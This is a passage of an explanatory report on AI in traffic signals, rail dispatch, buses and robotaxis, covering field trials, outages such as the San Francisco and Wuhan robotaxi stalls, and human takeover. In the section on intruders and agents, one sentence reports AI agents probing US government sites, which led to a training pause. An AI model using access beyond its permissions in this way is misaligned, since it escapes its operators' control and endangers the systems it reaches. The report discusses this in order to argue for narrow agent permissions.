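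The tool reads the timetable, train positions and track closures, then searches for the set of movements with the least total delay at passenger stops. It may recommend a different train order, another track or a place to overtake. It is meant to produce an answer within 30 seconds for suburban trains and within 60 seconds for mixed traffic. Most of this is mathematical optimisation, but machine-learned hints about train speeds make the search up to about 10% faster. The developers also tried learned hints about when to swap two trains, but found no significant benefit and left them out.

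ADA-PMB also makes recommendations, which a dispatcher accepts or rejects. A signaller checks that an accepted recommendation is safe before carrying it out. On parts of the Munich–Lindau line that no dispatcher monitors, the recommendations go directly to the signaller.

Deutsche Bahn measured the effect of automated recommendations about which train should go first where lines merge around Frankfurt. *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)* (Richta, 2025) reports that staff followed 7,183 recommendations and did not follow 3,048. When they followed the recommendations, trains did about 100 seconds better against the timetable on average. The effect was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station.

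The sample is large, but dispatchers chose which advice to follow. A dispatcher might hear by phone that a train has a faulty door and so ignore a recommendation to send it first. That train will probably lose time whatever the order, and the delay counts in the software's favour. Many such cases may have contributed to the 100 seconds. Deutsche Bahn could test this by hiding the recommendations on randomly chosen days and comparing delays across all trains. Richta also leads the team responsible for the tool, so an outside evaluation would be useful.

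One of the pilots is in the Stuttgart area, where ADA-PMB has covered about 950 trains a day between Stuttgart and Plochingen since April 2023. Deutsche Bahn had already announced an AI project to help dispatchers on the Stuttgart S-Bahn, the suburban rail network, after breakdowns, according to Global Railway Review's *Deutsche Bahn expands use of artificial intelligence to improve punctuality* (2021). Verband Region Stuttgart, the regional authority, reported that the S-Bahn's punctuality in 2024 was still far below its contract targets. The authority gives many reasons for this, so the shortfall does not show whether the AI helped.

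Another Deutsche Bahn project, KI Dispo, combines reinforcement learning with a simulation that forecasts the effect of a decision up to an hour ahead. It serves train companies' own dispatchers and aims to improve passengers' punctuality rather than to reduce the network's total delay. *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (Richta and Deutsch, 2024) states that the dispatcher "retains full authority to act". The paper gives no measured results for the system.

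### Why the field evidence is thin

A week on Route 81 produced 158 bus trips, whereas a single lane in the Webster example brought that many cars to a junction in ten minutes. Transit researchers therefore need much longer trials to collect as much data, and one accident can delay every bus in a short trial. Yet 11 of the 14 earlier trials and deployments of headway control that Rodriguez and colleagues list lasted four weeks or less. *Mitigating Bus Bunching with Reinforcement Learning Enhanced by Semantic Stop Embedding* (2026) still includes limited real-world evaluation among the field's gaps.

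Longer trials have to meet staffing and safety requirements that don't arise in a simulator, where a bus waits exactly as long as the program requires. Drivers have guaranteed breaks, which limit how far a controller can move a departure, and somebody has to pay supervisors to pass on its instructions. On railways, every new order of trains also has to pass a safety check.

Trial and error on a live route is no more practical for buses than for signals. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proposes learning from records of past trips on which nobody held the buses. Many operators already have such data, but because it includes no holds, the method has to infer what a three-minute hold, for example, would have done. A live trial would still have to test the result.

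### Portland: signals that expect the bus

Bus priority at traffic lights involves fewer people, since the signal changes and the driver drives on. The usual American version saves little, often less than 3 seconds per junction. According to *Next-Generation Transit Signal Priority with Advanced Arrival Time Prediction* (Cesme, Barrios and colleagues, 2025), one reason is that signals typically detect a bus only about 10 seconds before it arrives, so the light cannot change in time if a pedestrian has just started a 20-second crossing.

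Portland, Oregon, routinely uses a system that predicts bus arrivals on Division Street up to two minutes ahead. A neural network trained on past trips estimates when each bus will reach the next three junctions. Its inputs include the bus's speed, the stops still to come, the time of day and whether the doors are open. City engineers wrote the rules that turn the forecast into signal changes, and minimum green and crossing times still limit those changes.

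The early warning gives the controller more options under its rules. Suppose a bus is 90 seconds away and someone is waiting to cross Division Street. The controller can end the street's green early, let the person cross, and turn the light green again before the bus arrives. With only 10 seconds' notice, either the pedestrian or the bus would have to wait.

TriMet (2023), the local transit agency, announced that it would switch the priority off for a week to meet a federal testing requirement. Cesme and colleagues compared three settings in turn during weekday peaks between 16 May and 2 June 2023. With priority off, buses lost an average of 42 seconds at each major junction. The city's rules cut that by 69%, to 13 seconds. On a bus with 40 people aboard, this saves them a combined total of about 19 minutes at one junction.

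Smaller junctions had less delay to remove, so the average saving across all junctions was 9 seconds, or 45%. Ten junctions accounted for 70% of the total saving. Given the same forecasts, the controllers' standard priority rules achieved about two-thirds of the overall saving, so a city could get much of the benefit without writing its own rules.

Other road users faced little extra delay. Average car travel time along the corridor fell by 21 seconds on a 32-minute trip. Across ten cross-street approaches, the largest increase was 6 seconds. People crossing Division Street waited 6.6 seconds less in the afternoon and about the same in the morning. In the afternoon peak, however, the left-turn light from Division Street failed to clear its queue about four more times in two hours.

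No setting ran for much more than a week, and some of the researchers work for the city. But the trial controlled well for changes in traffic. At three junctions where the priority rules stayed essentially the same throughout, bus delay differed by less than a second between the three settings. The main gap is the lack of a fourth setting with ordinary 10-second detection. Without it, we can't tell how much of the saving came from the AI's forecasts and how much from rules that let a green light last up to 40 seconds longer.

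The buses saved 8.2 minutes per round trip. Cesme and colleagues estimate that this could cut operating costs by $650,000 a year, counting other routes that use part of the street. TriMet would have to shorten the timetable to save that money, because otherwise the buses would arrive early and wait.

### What joint control of signals and buses could add

In the trial, Portland's signals gave priority to every bus, including early ones. If an early bus is catching up with a late one, a green light brings them closer together. A controller that tracked both buses could give the late one a green light and make the early one wait at a red. Drivers obey red lights far more reliably than they followed supervisors' instructions in Chicago, so signals could help hold early buses back.

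It could also prevent the problem at stops just before a junction. If the light stayed red until the hold ended, the driver would gain nothing by leaving early. But cars behind the bus would also have to wait, so the controller would have to weigh their delay against the time saved at later stops.

Coordinating signal priority with holding early buses at stops would probably bring some gain. With Portland's own rules, the share of buses within three minutes of their planned 12-minute headway rose from 53% to 67%, which still left a third outside that range. TriMet had told drivers not to wait at stops when they ran early, so that the trial could measure speed. The trial therefore did not test priority and holding together, and neither did the Chicago pilots. In 2022 Pittsburgh planned to extend Surtrac to nearly 150 junctions, partly to reduce bus idling, according to Route Fifty's *Signals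 Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022). That is a step towards joint control, but its effect had not yet been measured. A city could try joint control without full delegation. For example, TriMet could send each bus's headway to the signals, and Portland's engineers could add a rule for early buses.

### On-demand buses and the cost of an empty seat

On-demand buses come closest to full delegation. Passengers book a trip on an app, and software groups the requests, sends a vehicle and chooses its route. The British government awarded £19.4 million for pilots of such services in rural and suburban England. *Rural Mobility Fund Phase 1 Evaluation* (Chatterjee, Beyazit and Shergold, 2025) examined 18 of them, using data up to September 2024.

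The on-demand minibus schemes carried an average of just over two passengers per vehicle-hour, according to UWE Bristol's *On-demand minibus services beneficial in rural areas but face financial challenges*. Fares brought in £2.01 per journey, or little more than £4 per vehicle-hour, which is not enough to pay the driver. The true number of passengers per hour is somewhat higher, because the calculation assumes that every vehicle was on the road for all its service hours, but fares from even twice as many passengers would not cover the driver's pay.

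BusAndTrainUser (2026), a transport blog, criticised the evaluation for leaving out operating costs and put the grant at roughly £23.55 per journey. That figure overstates the running cost, because the grant also paid for setting up the schemes and two authorities had not yet started theirs. Local officials reported that people could make trips that had been impossible before, which may justify a high subsidy for those who have no car and live in a village with no bus.

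Los Angeles has tried the idea in a large urban area. Its Metro Micro service carried about 2,305 passengers on an average weekday in 2024, against a goal of 5,090, and each trip cost $62.97 in early 2023, according to Streetsblog LA (2024). LAist reports that the cost later fell to $42, more than four times the average on Metro's buses, and then to about $29. A higher fare accounted for part of the second drop. LA Metro (2025) still described the service as a pilot and had split the software and vehicle operations into separate contracts to reduce costs.

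Better routing can save some of this money by cutting empty mileage, but it cannot put more people in a minibus if few want to travel in the same direction at the same time. Where many do, a fixed route usually carries them more cheaply. In Los Angeles, 19% of Metro Micro customers used it to reach a bus or train, which helps those routes. The overall effect on fixed routes also depends on how many of the other 81% would otherwise have taken a bus, which the 19% figure does not measure.

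### Deliveries and the loading bay

Delivery vans need kerb space as well as road space. If two vans from different companies reach a shopping street together and each needs the only loading bay for ten minutes, the second stops in the traffic lane. Like the broken-down van in the earlier example, it can soon block the junction behind it and hold up a full bus.

City software could give the vans slots ten minutes apart, and the second driver could make another delivery first. A company's own routing program can't arrange this because it has no access to competitors' arrival times. The companies would have to share their schedules with the city, and the system would need spare slots for vans stuck in traffic. If drivers could ignore the slots, the system would only be giving advice, with the same compliance problem as in Chicago. If it allocated every bay automatically, the city would have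 fully delegated control of that part of the street.

The results for buses and trains do not apply to deliveries, because a transit agency can instruct its own drivers, while a city would have to coordinate many rival companies whose vans may make dozens of stops a day. A useful pilot would compare how long vans block a lane on a street with bookable delivery slots and on a similar street without them. It should also record how far the vans drive, because a driver who circles the block until a slot opens only moves the delay to another street.

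## How these systems fail, and whether people can take over

Failures have many causes, from a broken detector to a power cut across a third of a city, but most of them lead to queues. A controller that gives a street too little green time can block the junction upstream within minutes, as can a van stopped in a traffic lane. To take over in time, people have to notice the problem and act before the queue reaches that junction.

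### Four minutes to block a junction

At 7.5 metres per queued car, a lane 150 metres long holds about 20 cars. If five more cars enter an empty lane each minute than leave it, it fills in:

(150 / 7.5) / 5 = 4 minutes

The next car then stops inside the junction behind the full lane and blocks the cross street. If 10 cars a minute arrive on the cross street and its lane is the same length, that lane fills in another two minutes, and the queue reaches a second junction six minutes after the trouble began. Lanes are rarely empty at the start. If 10 cars are already waiting in the first lane, it fills in two minutes instead of four.

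Repairs take far longer. Shropshire Council's *Signal fault categorisation* gives engineers in that English county four hours to repair a serious fault before they must switch the signals off and put up warning boards. Four hours may be reasonable for damaged equipment, but it is 60 times as long as the lane takes to fill, so only an automatic response can help in the first few minutes.

### What a conflict monitor does not detect

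The conflict monitor automatically and very quickly stops conflicting greens, whether the cause is a bad program, a damaged cable or an intruder, but it has no information about traffic.

| What goes wrong | Does the monitor act? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting streets get green together | Yes | Rules in the signal controller |
| A side street waits ten minutes at red | No | A maximum red time |
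| A green sends cars into a full road | No | A detector at the exit that ends the green |
| An ambulance is stuck in a queue | No | A priority request from the dispatch centre |
| A whole county runs midday timings at rush hour | No | An alarm that compares the current plan with the scheduled one |

The last of these happened in Montgomery County, Maryland, in November 2009, when the central computer failed to switch the lights to their rush-hour timings and caused two days of gridlock (Washington Times, 2009). About 750 signals depended on that computer, and the failed equipment was more than 25 years old (Washington Examiner, *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system*, 2009). A junction running the wrong plan still shows its greens in a legal order, so its conflict monitor does not trip. The county's system was not AI, but the monitor would also fail to detect equally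 poor timings chosen by an AI controller.

### Wrong or missing sensor data

A dead detector can make a full lane look empty, which is how traffic jammed under max pressure control in the simulations by Al Rafi and colleagues. A detector that is stuck on has the opposite effect. Suppose a side street needs 15 seconds of green in each 90-second cycle, but its faulty detector keeps extending the phase to the maximum of 45. The avenue then loses 20 minutes of green every hour.

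Adaptive systems wear out in this way if nobody maintains the detectors. Cebu City in the Philippines bought SCATS, and SunStar's editorial *Aging lights* describes problems there that better software would not have fixed: most of the street sensors were failing, and the central system no longer worked properly.

A city can check whether each sensor reading is plausible. If cars arrive at random, the chance that none arrives in a given period is e^(−n), where n is the average number for that period. A busy lane with five cars a minute has practically no chance of five empty minutes, so a count of zero there means a fault or a blocked road. On a side street with one car every two minutes, the chance is e^(−2.5), or about 8%, so a five-minute check would often raise false alarms. Waiting 14 minutes reduces the chance to about one in 1,100, but leaves a real fault undetected for longer.

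When a reading fails the check, the controller can substitute the usual count for that hour or switch the junction to a fixed plan. The usual count is a poor substitute if a crew has closed the lane. Comparing readings from neighbouring junctions helps here. If the junction upstream has just sent ten cars towards a detector and it registers none, either the detector has failed or something has stopped the cars, and both possibilities are worth checking on camera.

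### Late and lost commands

An ambulance travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in 30 seconds. If the command to clear its route arrives 30 seconds late, the ambulance may already be stuck behind the cars that the green light was meant to clear. A late green can even do harm if the ambulance has already turned onto another street, because it takes green time away from that street.

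One defence is to give each command an expiry time, so that the cabinet discards orders more than a few seconds old. The cabinet also needs a fallback for when no valid order arrives. When a server outage in Hobart, Australia, cut the link between SCATS and the traffic lights, the lights went back to independent default timings. GovTech Review's *Server outage disrupted Hobart traffic system* calls this a completely safe mode. It was safe against collisions, but staff could no longer adjust the timings to the traffic.

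A lost link can also prevent people from taking over. New York's transport officials reportedly lost remote access to the traffic lights when a GPS date rollover disrupted the city's wireless network, according to Government Technology's *Avoidable Outage Continues to Plague NYC Wireless Network*. The city had advance warning of the rollover. If an AI controller and its human backup use the same network, one fault can cut off both. A second link through a different carrier is easy to cut from a budget because it costs money every month and may go unused for years.

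### Closures, crowds and floods

A controller with perfect data can still respond badly to a situation its training didn't include. Suppose a procession crosses an avenue for 40 minutes. The detectors register a long queue on the avenue, so the controller gives it more green time, but the cars can't move because people are walking across the road. The parallel street, which now carries the diverted traffic, gets less green time than usual. In an evacuation, nearly everyone drives in the same direction, and a controller that keeps dividing green time between directions wastes much of it on roads into the danger area.

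The best-recorded cases come from robotaxis, where software drives and remote staff answer questions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries more than half a million passengers a week. ynet's *איבדו שליטה* (2026) reports that at least 13 Waymo cars drove into closed freeway work zones in April and May 2026, seven of them in the San Francisco area on a single day. Waymo issued a software recall for almost 3,900 vehicles in June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed work zone, on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

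California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, and the company stopped its freeway rides in its other American markets. Waymo said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Thirteen entries are few compared with the number of trips, though this report has no comparable figure for human drivers. But cars with identical software can make the same mistake seven times in one area on one day, which human drivers rarely do, and the recall did not stop the mistake from happening again.

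Floods led to a similar sequence of events. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and later paused service in Atlanta when another did the same. On 18 November its cars stopped in flooded San Francisco streets and blocked intersections, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. Stopping before deep water is better than driving into it because it protects the passenger, but it holds up everyone behind.

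A city can't train a controller on every event, but it usually knows about a procession or a closure in advance. Staff can enter the closure as data, load a timing plan written for the event, and suspend the AI controller in the affected area until the event ends. California's emergency officials can now do something similar with driverless cars by sending the operating company an electronic boundary. Under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must direct its fleet to leave the area within two minutes.

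Ordering self-driving cars to leave an area works only if they have a way out. On 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and unexpected closures after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge trapped around a dozen Waymo cars, some until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). A boundary to keep the cars out would have had to be in place before the crowd arrived.

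### Controllers that pass a queue along

Traffic across a network sometimes gets worse even though each controller does what its designers intended. Suppose junction A adds 10 seconds of green to a congested approach in every one-minute cycle. At 2 seconds per car, five extra cars a minute drive on to junction B, which cannot let any more through. For four minutes A's figures improve, as its queue falls by 20 cars. Those 20 cars then fill the lane between A and B, so A's extra green time no longer lets more cars through.

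Junction B may respond by giving its cross street less green time, and the queue there then grows towards a third junction. Each decision makes sense for its own junction, so the fault shows only in the total number of cars waiting in the area, which has not fallen.

Max pressure reduces this problem by subtracting the queue ahead from the queue waiting at the signal, and SCOOT's upstream detectors can serve the same purpose. A rule filter can also end A's green whenever cars stand still on the exit, whichever controller requested the green. These defences need data from the other side of the junction, so they are hardest to apply where two organisations' systems meet, such as when a navigation company diverts drivers onto a street whose signals belong to the city.

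If software that diverts traffic compares two routes every ten minutes and sends all drivers to the faster one, that route soon becomes the slower one and the software sends everybody back. Diverting a tenth of the drivers at a time would let the operator check the effect before the next change.

### San Francisco, December 2025

A queue at one junction is easier to contain than a fault that reaches hundreds of junctions or cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop in the road.

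Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the decision first. On that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waited in traffic for an answer. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

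The backlog grows in the same way as a street queue. If 30 workers each answer one request a minute and 45 requests arrive each minute, 150 cars will be waiting after ten minutes. A new request will then take five minutes to be answered, longer than the 150-metre lane takes to fill. More staff would help only if they were already on shift.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Even at two minutes each, the stoppages add up to about 53 hours. If the Bay Area fleet had just over 800 cars, as Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, many cars must have stopped more than once, and accounts of more than 1,500 stalled cars cannot be right.

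At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Roadside crews, tow trucks and, in two cases, first responders had to move a little over 60 cars.

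The emergency hotline also became overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. If a queue grew by five cars a minute, it would gain 265 cars in that time, enough to fill 13 lanes, each 150 metres long.

Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026. It had updated its cars with information about regional outages so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the signals were out, and it said it had improved staffing for major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo did not say how many extra people it had hired for surges and, according to SFCTA, declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

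One operator for 43 cars may be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem within minutes. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, therefore wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thinks regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An earthquake could knock out power, phone networks and roads together, so a test in which only the traffic signals fail would be too easy.

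California's new rules address several of these failures. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override and report when their vehicles become immobilised. The DMV can limit the size of a fleet. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). The 30-second rule covers only how quickly someone answers, and fire officials told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a car even after they pick up.

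### Wuhan, March 2026

In Wuhan, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, lost their connection while the traffic lights kept working. Police began receiving reports of stationary robotaxis at about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer put the number of stalled cars at 100 or more (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

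The police gave only "system failure" as a preliminary cause. A later article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Some were on main roads and elevated highways. Other drivers rear-ended several of the cars, though the police reported no injuries.

The cars' fallback, which was to stop, caused the obstruction. Stopping is a reasonable response for one car on a quiet street, and its designers may have thought so. On a busy elevated road it puts passengers in the path of traffic, and when 100 cars stop, they also close lanes across the city. The doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside because of the traffic around them. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. One passenger was cut off each time he pressed the emergency button, and he called customer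 service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. It was carrying passengers again in three districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A draft Chinese national standard would require an automated car that loses its connection to handle the problem itself instead of leaving it to remote staff. Cars that can reach the next exit or a hard shoulder without a cloud connection would need far fewer rescuers.

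### Keeping a shared fault small

Traffic signals are also hard to replace with people when many fail at once. Flashing red works tolerably at one junction, because police can direct traffic there and drivers can avoid it, but no city has enough spare officers to cover a hundred or more junctions. A storm in Austin, Texas, in 2023 cut power or communications to about 40% of the city's signals and left 118 completely dark at the worst point, according to Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc hazards across Austin* (2023).

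Battery backup prevents some of these failures. The Australian Capital Territory is installing it, and police there no longer regularly have to direct traffic by hand in a power cut, according to the ACT Government's *Traffic signals*. Local timing plans help when the central computer fails. Montgomery County's signals failed again in 2010, three years into a $35 million effort to let every light run without the central computer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery computers snarl morning commute again* (2010). NBC Washington attributed one breakdown after 2009 to a leaking air conditioner that apparently cut the computer's power, an ordinary kind of fault that could also stop a modern AI server.

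Restarting is also risky, because a controller that has just rebooted may estimate a queue of zero while the streets are full. It should run a fixed plan for several cycles, until its detectors have collected new counts. Operators can then switch on the AI at a few junctions, compare its estimates with the camera footage, and move on to the next group. If 200 junctions restart in groups of 20, ten minutes apart, the last group waits 90 minutes. That delays some drivers, but a fault that returns will affect 20 junctions instead of 200. Waymo also worked in stages when it paused its service during the blackout, telling its cars to park so that it could return them to depots in waves.

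The same caution applies to updates. If a new version goes to ten junctions on Monday and the rest a week later, a fault in it can't jam the whole city on the first day.

### Intruders and agents with too much access

Remote control also gives an intruder a way in. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) examined a working US signal network and found security flaws that they blamed on systemic failures by its designers. With the road agency's permission, they took control of signals in the network, which had nearly 100 junctions (MIT Technology Review, 2014). The study is 12 years old and covers one network, so it cannot show how many cities have the same flaws today.

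In *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, an article about a planned trial in Queensland, Mirjalili (2026) points out that an intruder could freeze the lights or change their timing. The monitor would catch conflicting greens but not bad timings. Bad timings may also be harder to spot under an AI controller, which changes timings all day, than under a fixed plan, where any unexpected change is suspicious.

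Cities can authenticate every command, keep signal equipment off public networks and store a record of changes where an intruder can't edit it. Limits inside the signal cabinet, such as a minimum green time, add protection even if an intruder gets in, because they apply no matter who sends the command.

Software agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on their own, can also use access that nobody meant them to have. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government sites. A traffic agent should therefore have narrow permissions. It may read detector data and propose green times, but its account should not be able to change the limits, the logs or its own access.

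### How quickly people can take over

Direct measurements of how fast signal operators notice and correct a failing AI controller are scarce. Recorded incidents give a rough idea instead.

| Incident | What people waited for | Time |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2025 | An answer on the emergency hotline | Up to 53 minutes |
| Wuhan, 2026 | Rescue of some passengers | Nearly 2 hours |
| Cebu City, 2019 | Signals at 14 major junctions to work again | 7 hours |
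| Montgomery County, 2009 | Rush-hour timings to return | 2 days |

The Cebu figure comes from SunStar's *Traffic lights in Cebu City to be upgraded* (2019), which attributes the shutdown to a fault in the board that synchronises the lights. These times are a mix of telephone delays, rescue and repair. They are closer to the worst case than to the average because news outlets rarely cover a failure that staff fix in three minutes. But even the shortest is 13 times as long as the lane in the example takes to fill.

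Operators can take over only after they notice a failure. In an older survey summarised in FHWA's *Arterial Management Program*, Los Angeles had seven transportation engineers in its control centre for 2,912 signals, or 416 signals each. If all seven were on duty and divided the junctions equally, spending five seconds on each, one round would take about 35 minutes.

Alarms can direct the control room staff's attention, but only if most are real. Suppose each of the 2,912 junctions has a 1% chance of a false alarm every hour. The control room would then get about 29 false alarms an hour, or one every two minutes, and staff would soon start closing them unread. Grouping alarms by street and showing only those where a queue is growing would reduce the number.

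The operator then has to understand the cause. Someone who sees a jam on a screen may not know whether it comes from a crash, a failed detector or the controller itself, and each calls for a different response. Switching to a fixed plan needs the least diagnosis. Operators should be able to switch a whole district with one button, and the fixed plan has to be recent enough to work.

The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) found that eye contact, gestures and conversation at the scene resolved problems much faster than the remote substitutes that driverless-car companies offered. In city records, the cars' unexpected stops lasted from minutes to hours. An officer can immediately wave a bus past an obstruction, but only at one junction.

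Keeping operators skilled is harder than keeping enough of them. Practitioners who worked with SCATS warn in AITPM's *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills* against starting the system and then leaving it alone. New freeways and one-way streets change the traffic, so an operator who knows the area has to revisit the settings. AITPM represents traffic professionals, who have an interest in keeping such jobs, and the warning is based on experience rather than a measured loss of skill.

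Planned drills would give crews practice at manual operation that real failures are too rare to provide. If an AI controller fails twice a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face a failure about once every two and a half years. Few people stay good at something they do that rarely, and a more reliable controller would give them even less practice. Switching to manual operation once a month would give each crew a turn about every five months. Drills held on quiet mornings would also expose an outdated fallback plan while the AI controller is still available to take back the junctions.

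## Whose waiting time counts

Even a controller that never fails has to decide who waits. Suppose a bus with 40 people aboard is about to miss a green light. Extending the green would save the bus 30 seconds but make 12 cars on the cross street, carrying an average of 1.3 people each, wait 10 seconds longer.

A controller that counts vehicles compares 30 vehicle-seconds saved with 120 lost, and does not extend the green. A controller that counts person-delay, which is waiting time summed over people rather than vehicles, compares 1,200 person-seconds saved (40 people × 30 seconds) with 156 lost (12 vehicles × 1.3 people × 10 seconds), and extends it. The two controllers can have identical detectors and software and differ only in their objective, the quantity each is set to reduce.

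Counting people requires an estimate of how many are on the bus. The extension still goes ahead with six aboard, when it saves 180 person-seconds, but not with five, when it saves 150, which is less than the cars lose. A controller that assumes 40 people on every bus will hold up the cross street for nearly empty buses late at night.

Pedestrians can also change the decision. If the bus carries six people and three others are waiting to cross in front of it, those three also lose 10 seconds each. The total loss is then 186 person-seconds, so the controller should refuse. If no sensor detects the pedestrians, the controller leaves them out of the total and gives the bus its green. A push button only partly solves this, because it normally registers the same request for one person as for thirty.

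### Surtrac's pedestrians

Pedestrians in Pittsburgh had this problem with Surtrac, which minimises vehicles' delay and relied mainly on cameras pointed at traffic. Early in its deployment, people on foot reported very long waits at signals tuned for cars, according to Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (2018). Near the Bakery Square development, pedestrians complained that the walk lights' timing was confusing. The city had to adjust it, a municipal traffic engineer told Daniels (2015) in *CMU, Pittsburgh's Surtrac program aims to ease traffic congestion*.

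The walk signal across a busy avenue usually comes with the side street's green. When few cars are waiting on the side street, a scheduler that counts only vehicles is unlikely to stop traffic on the avenue. In The Pitt News' *Traffic signals get smart*, Todd Derr, a volunteer with the advocacy group BikePGH, said pressing the walk button did not seem to bring the signal any sooner. He thought that in practice this encouraged jaywalking.

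Mobility Lab credits local community groups with helping Surtrac's operators respond quickly. But in 2022, Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* still described longer waits for pedestrians and cyclists. It quoted the city's chief traffic engineer as saying that the initial system was "very good at moving cars" but had some flaws common to adaptive systems. Stephen Smith, who led Surtrac's development, said its scheduling model applies equally to pedestrians. They are difficult to detect, however, because they stop, turn round and walk against the flow.

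Smith's team also built PedPal, a phone app described in a report from Carnegie Mellon University. It lets people with disabilities tell the signal that they want to cross and what they need in order to cross safely. *Safe Intersection Crossing for Pedestrians with Disabilities* (Smith and Rubinstein, 2021) describes work still under way to locate users accurately enough to know which corner they had reached. An app also leaves out everyone who does not have it.

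The broader remedy was an upgrade that coordinated Surtrac's timings with the walk signals. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* gives a forecast from a preliminary analysis at selected junctions, in which walk time would rise by 20% to 70%. Waits would fall by much less than that. For people who arrive at random and start crossing only during the walk signal, the average wait is:

wait = (C − W)² / 2C

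C is the cycle length and W is the length of the walk signal. With a 100-second cycle and a 10-second walk signal, pedestrians wait 40.5 seconds on average. Making the walk signal 70% longer cuts the average wait by 15%, to 34.4 seconds, while making it 20% longer cuts the wait by only 4%.

In November 2018, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac Adaptive Traffic Signal System* said researchers would assess the upgrade's effect on pedestrian crossing time. It reports that Surtrac had cut vehicles' waits by 40% but gives no figure for pedestrians. The university does not appear to have published one since. The complaints don't measure how much longer pedestrians waited, and without measurements nobody outside the project can tell whether the upgrade solved the problem.

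TREC's *Exploring Pedestrian Responsive Traffic Signal Timing Strategies In Urban Areas*, a 2014 dissertation project, developed low-cost methods for extracting data on button presses and pedestrian delay from existing signal controllers. These data miss people who never press the button, so a city would also need some counts by camera or by hand.

Sydney has tried counting pedestrians directly at a crossing near Manly's ferry wharf, where the crowd can grow from a dozen people to more than a thousand within minutes. Thermal cameras measure the crowd, and SCATS adjusts the length or frequency of the walk signals to suit. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports that 34% fewer people stepped out on the flashing red signal. The announcement does not explain how officials measured this, and it gives no waiting times for pedestrians or drivers. The trial does show that a city can add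 pedestrian detection to an older adaptive system without replacing it.

### Counting every person equally

Few developers of learned controllers have tried to include pedestrians. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on reinforcement learning across several junctions and found only two that counted them in the reward. Their own controller counts, second by second, everyone in a vehicle moving slower than 5 kilometres an hour and everyone waiting at a crossing:

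reward = −(a × delayed people in vehicles + b × delayed pedestrians)

The team set both weights, a and b, to 1, so that each person counts equally. The table gives average delays in seconds from simulations of a road corridor in Melbourne. CMRM is a rival learned controller.

| Controller | Off-peak, per vehicle | Off-peak, per pedestrian | Rush hour, per vehicle | Rush hour, per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
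| Fixed plan from Webster's formula | 166 | 317 | 311 | 304 |
| CMRM | 156 | 46 | 238 | 57 |
| Controller that counts people | 98 | 77 | 134 | 72 |

Off-peak, the controller that counts people caused 31% less total person-delay than CMRM, but pedestrians waited 31 seconds longer. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because far more people were travelling in vehicles. With equal weights, the larger group contributes more to the total, so the two groups do not wait equally long. A city that wants shorter waits for pedestrians could raise b above 1, but drivers and bus passengers would probably wait longer.

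Pedestrians waited far less under both learned controllers than under the fixed plan. The fixed plan's figure of 317 seconds is hard to interpret because it is more than twice the longest usual cycle. It may cover several crossings per person or a crossing too crowded to clear at once. The controller also needs data on how many people are in each vehicle. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating car occupancy and counting pedestrians with Bluetooth scanners, which would require collecting more of the data that worries critics such as Cugurullo.

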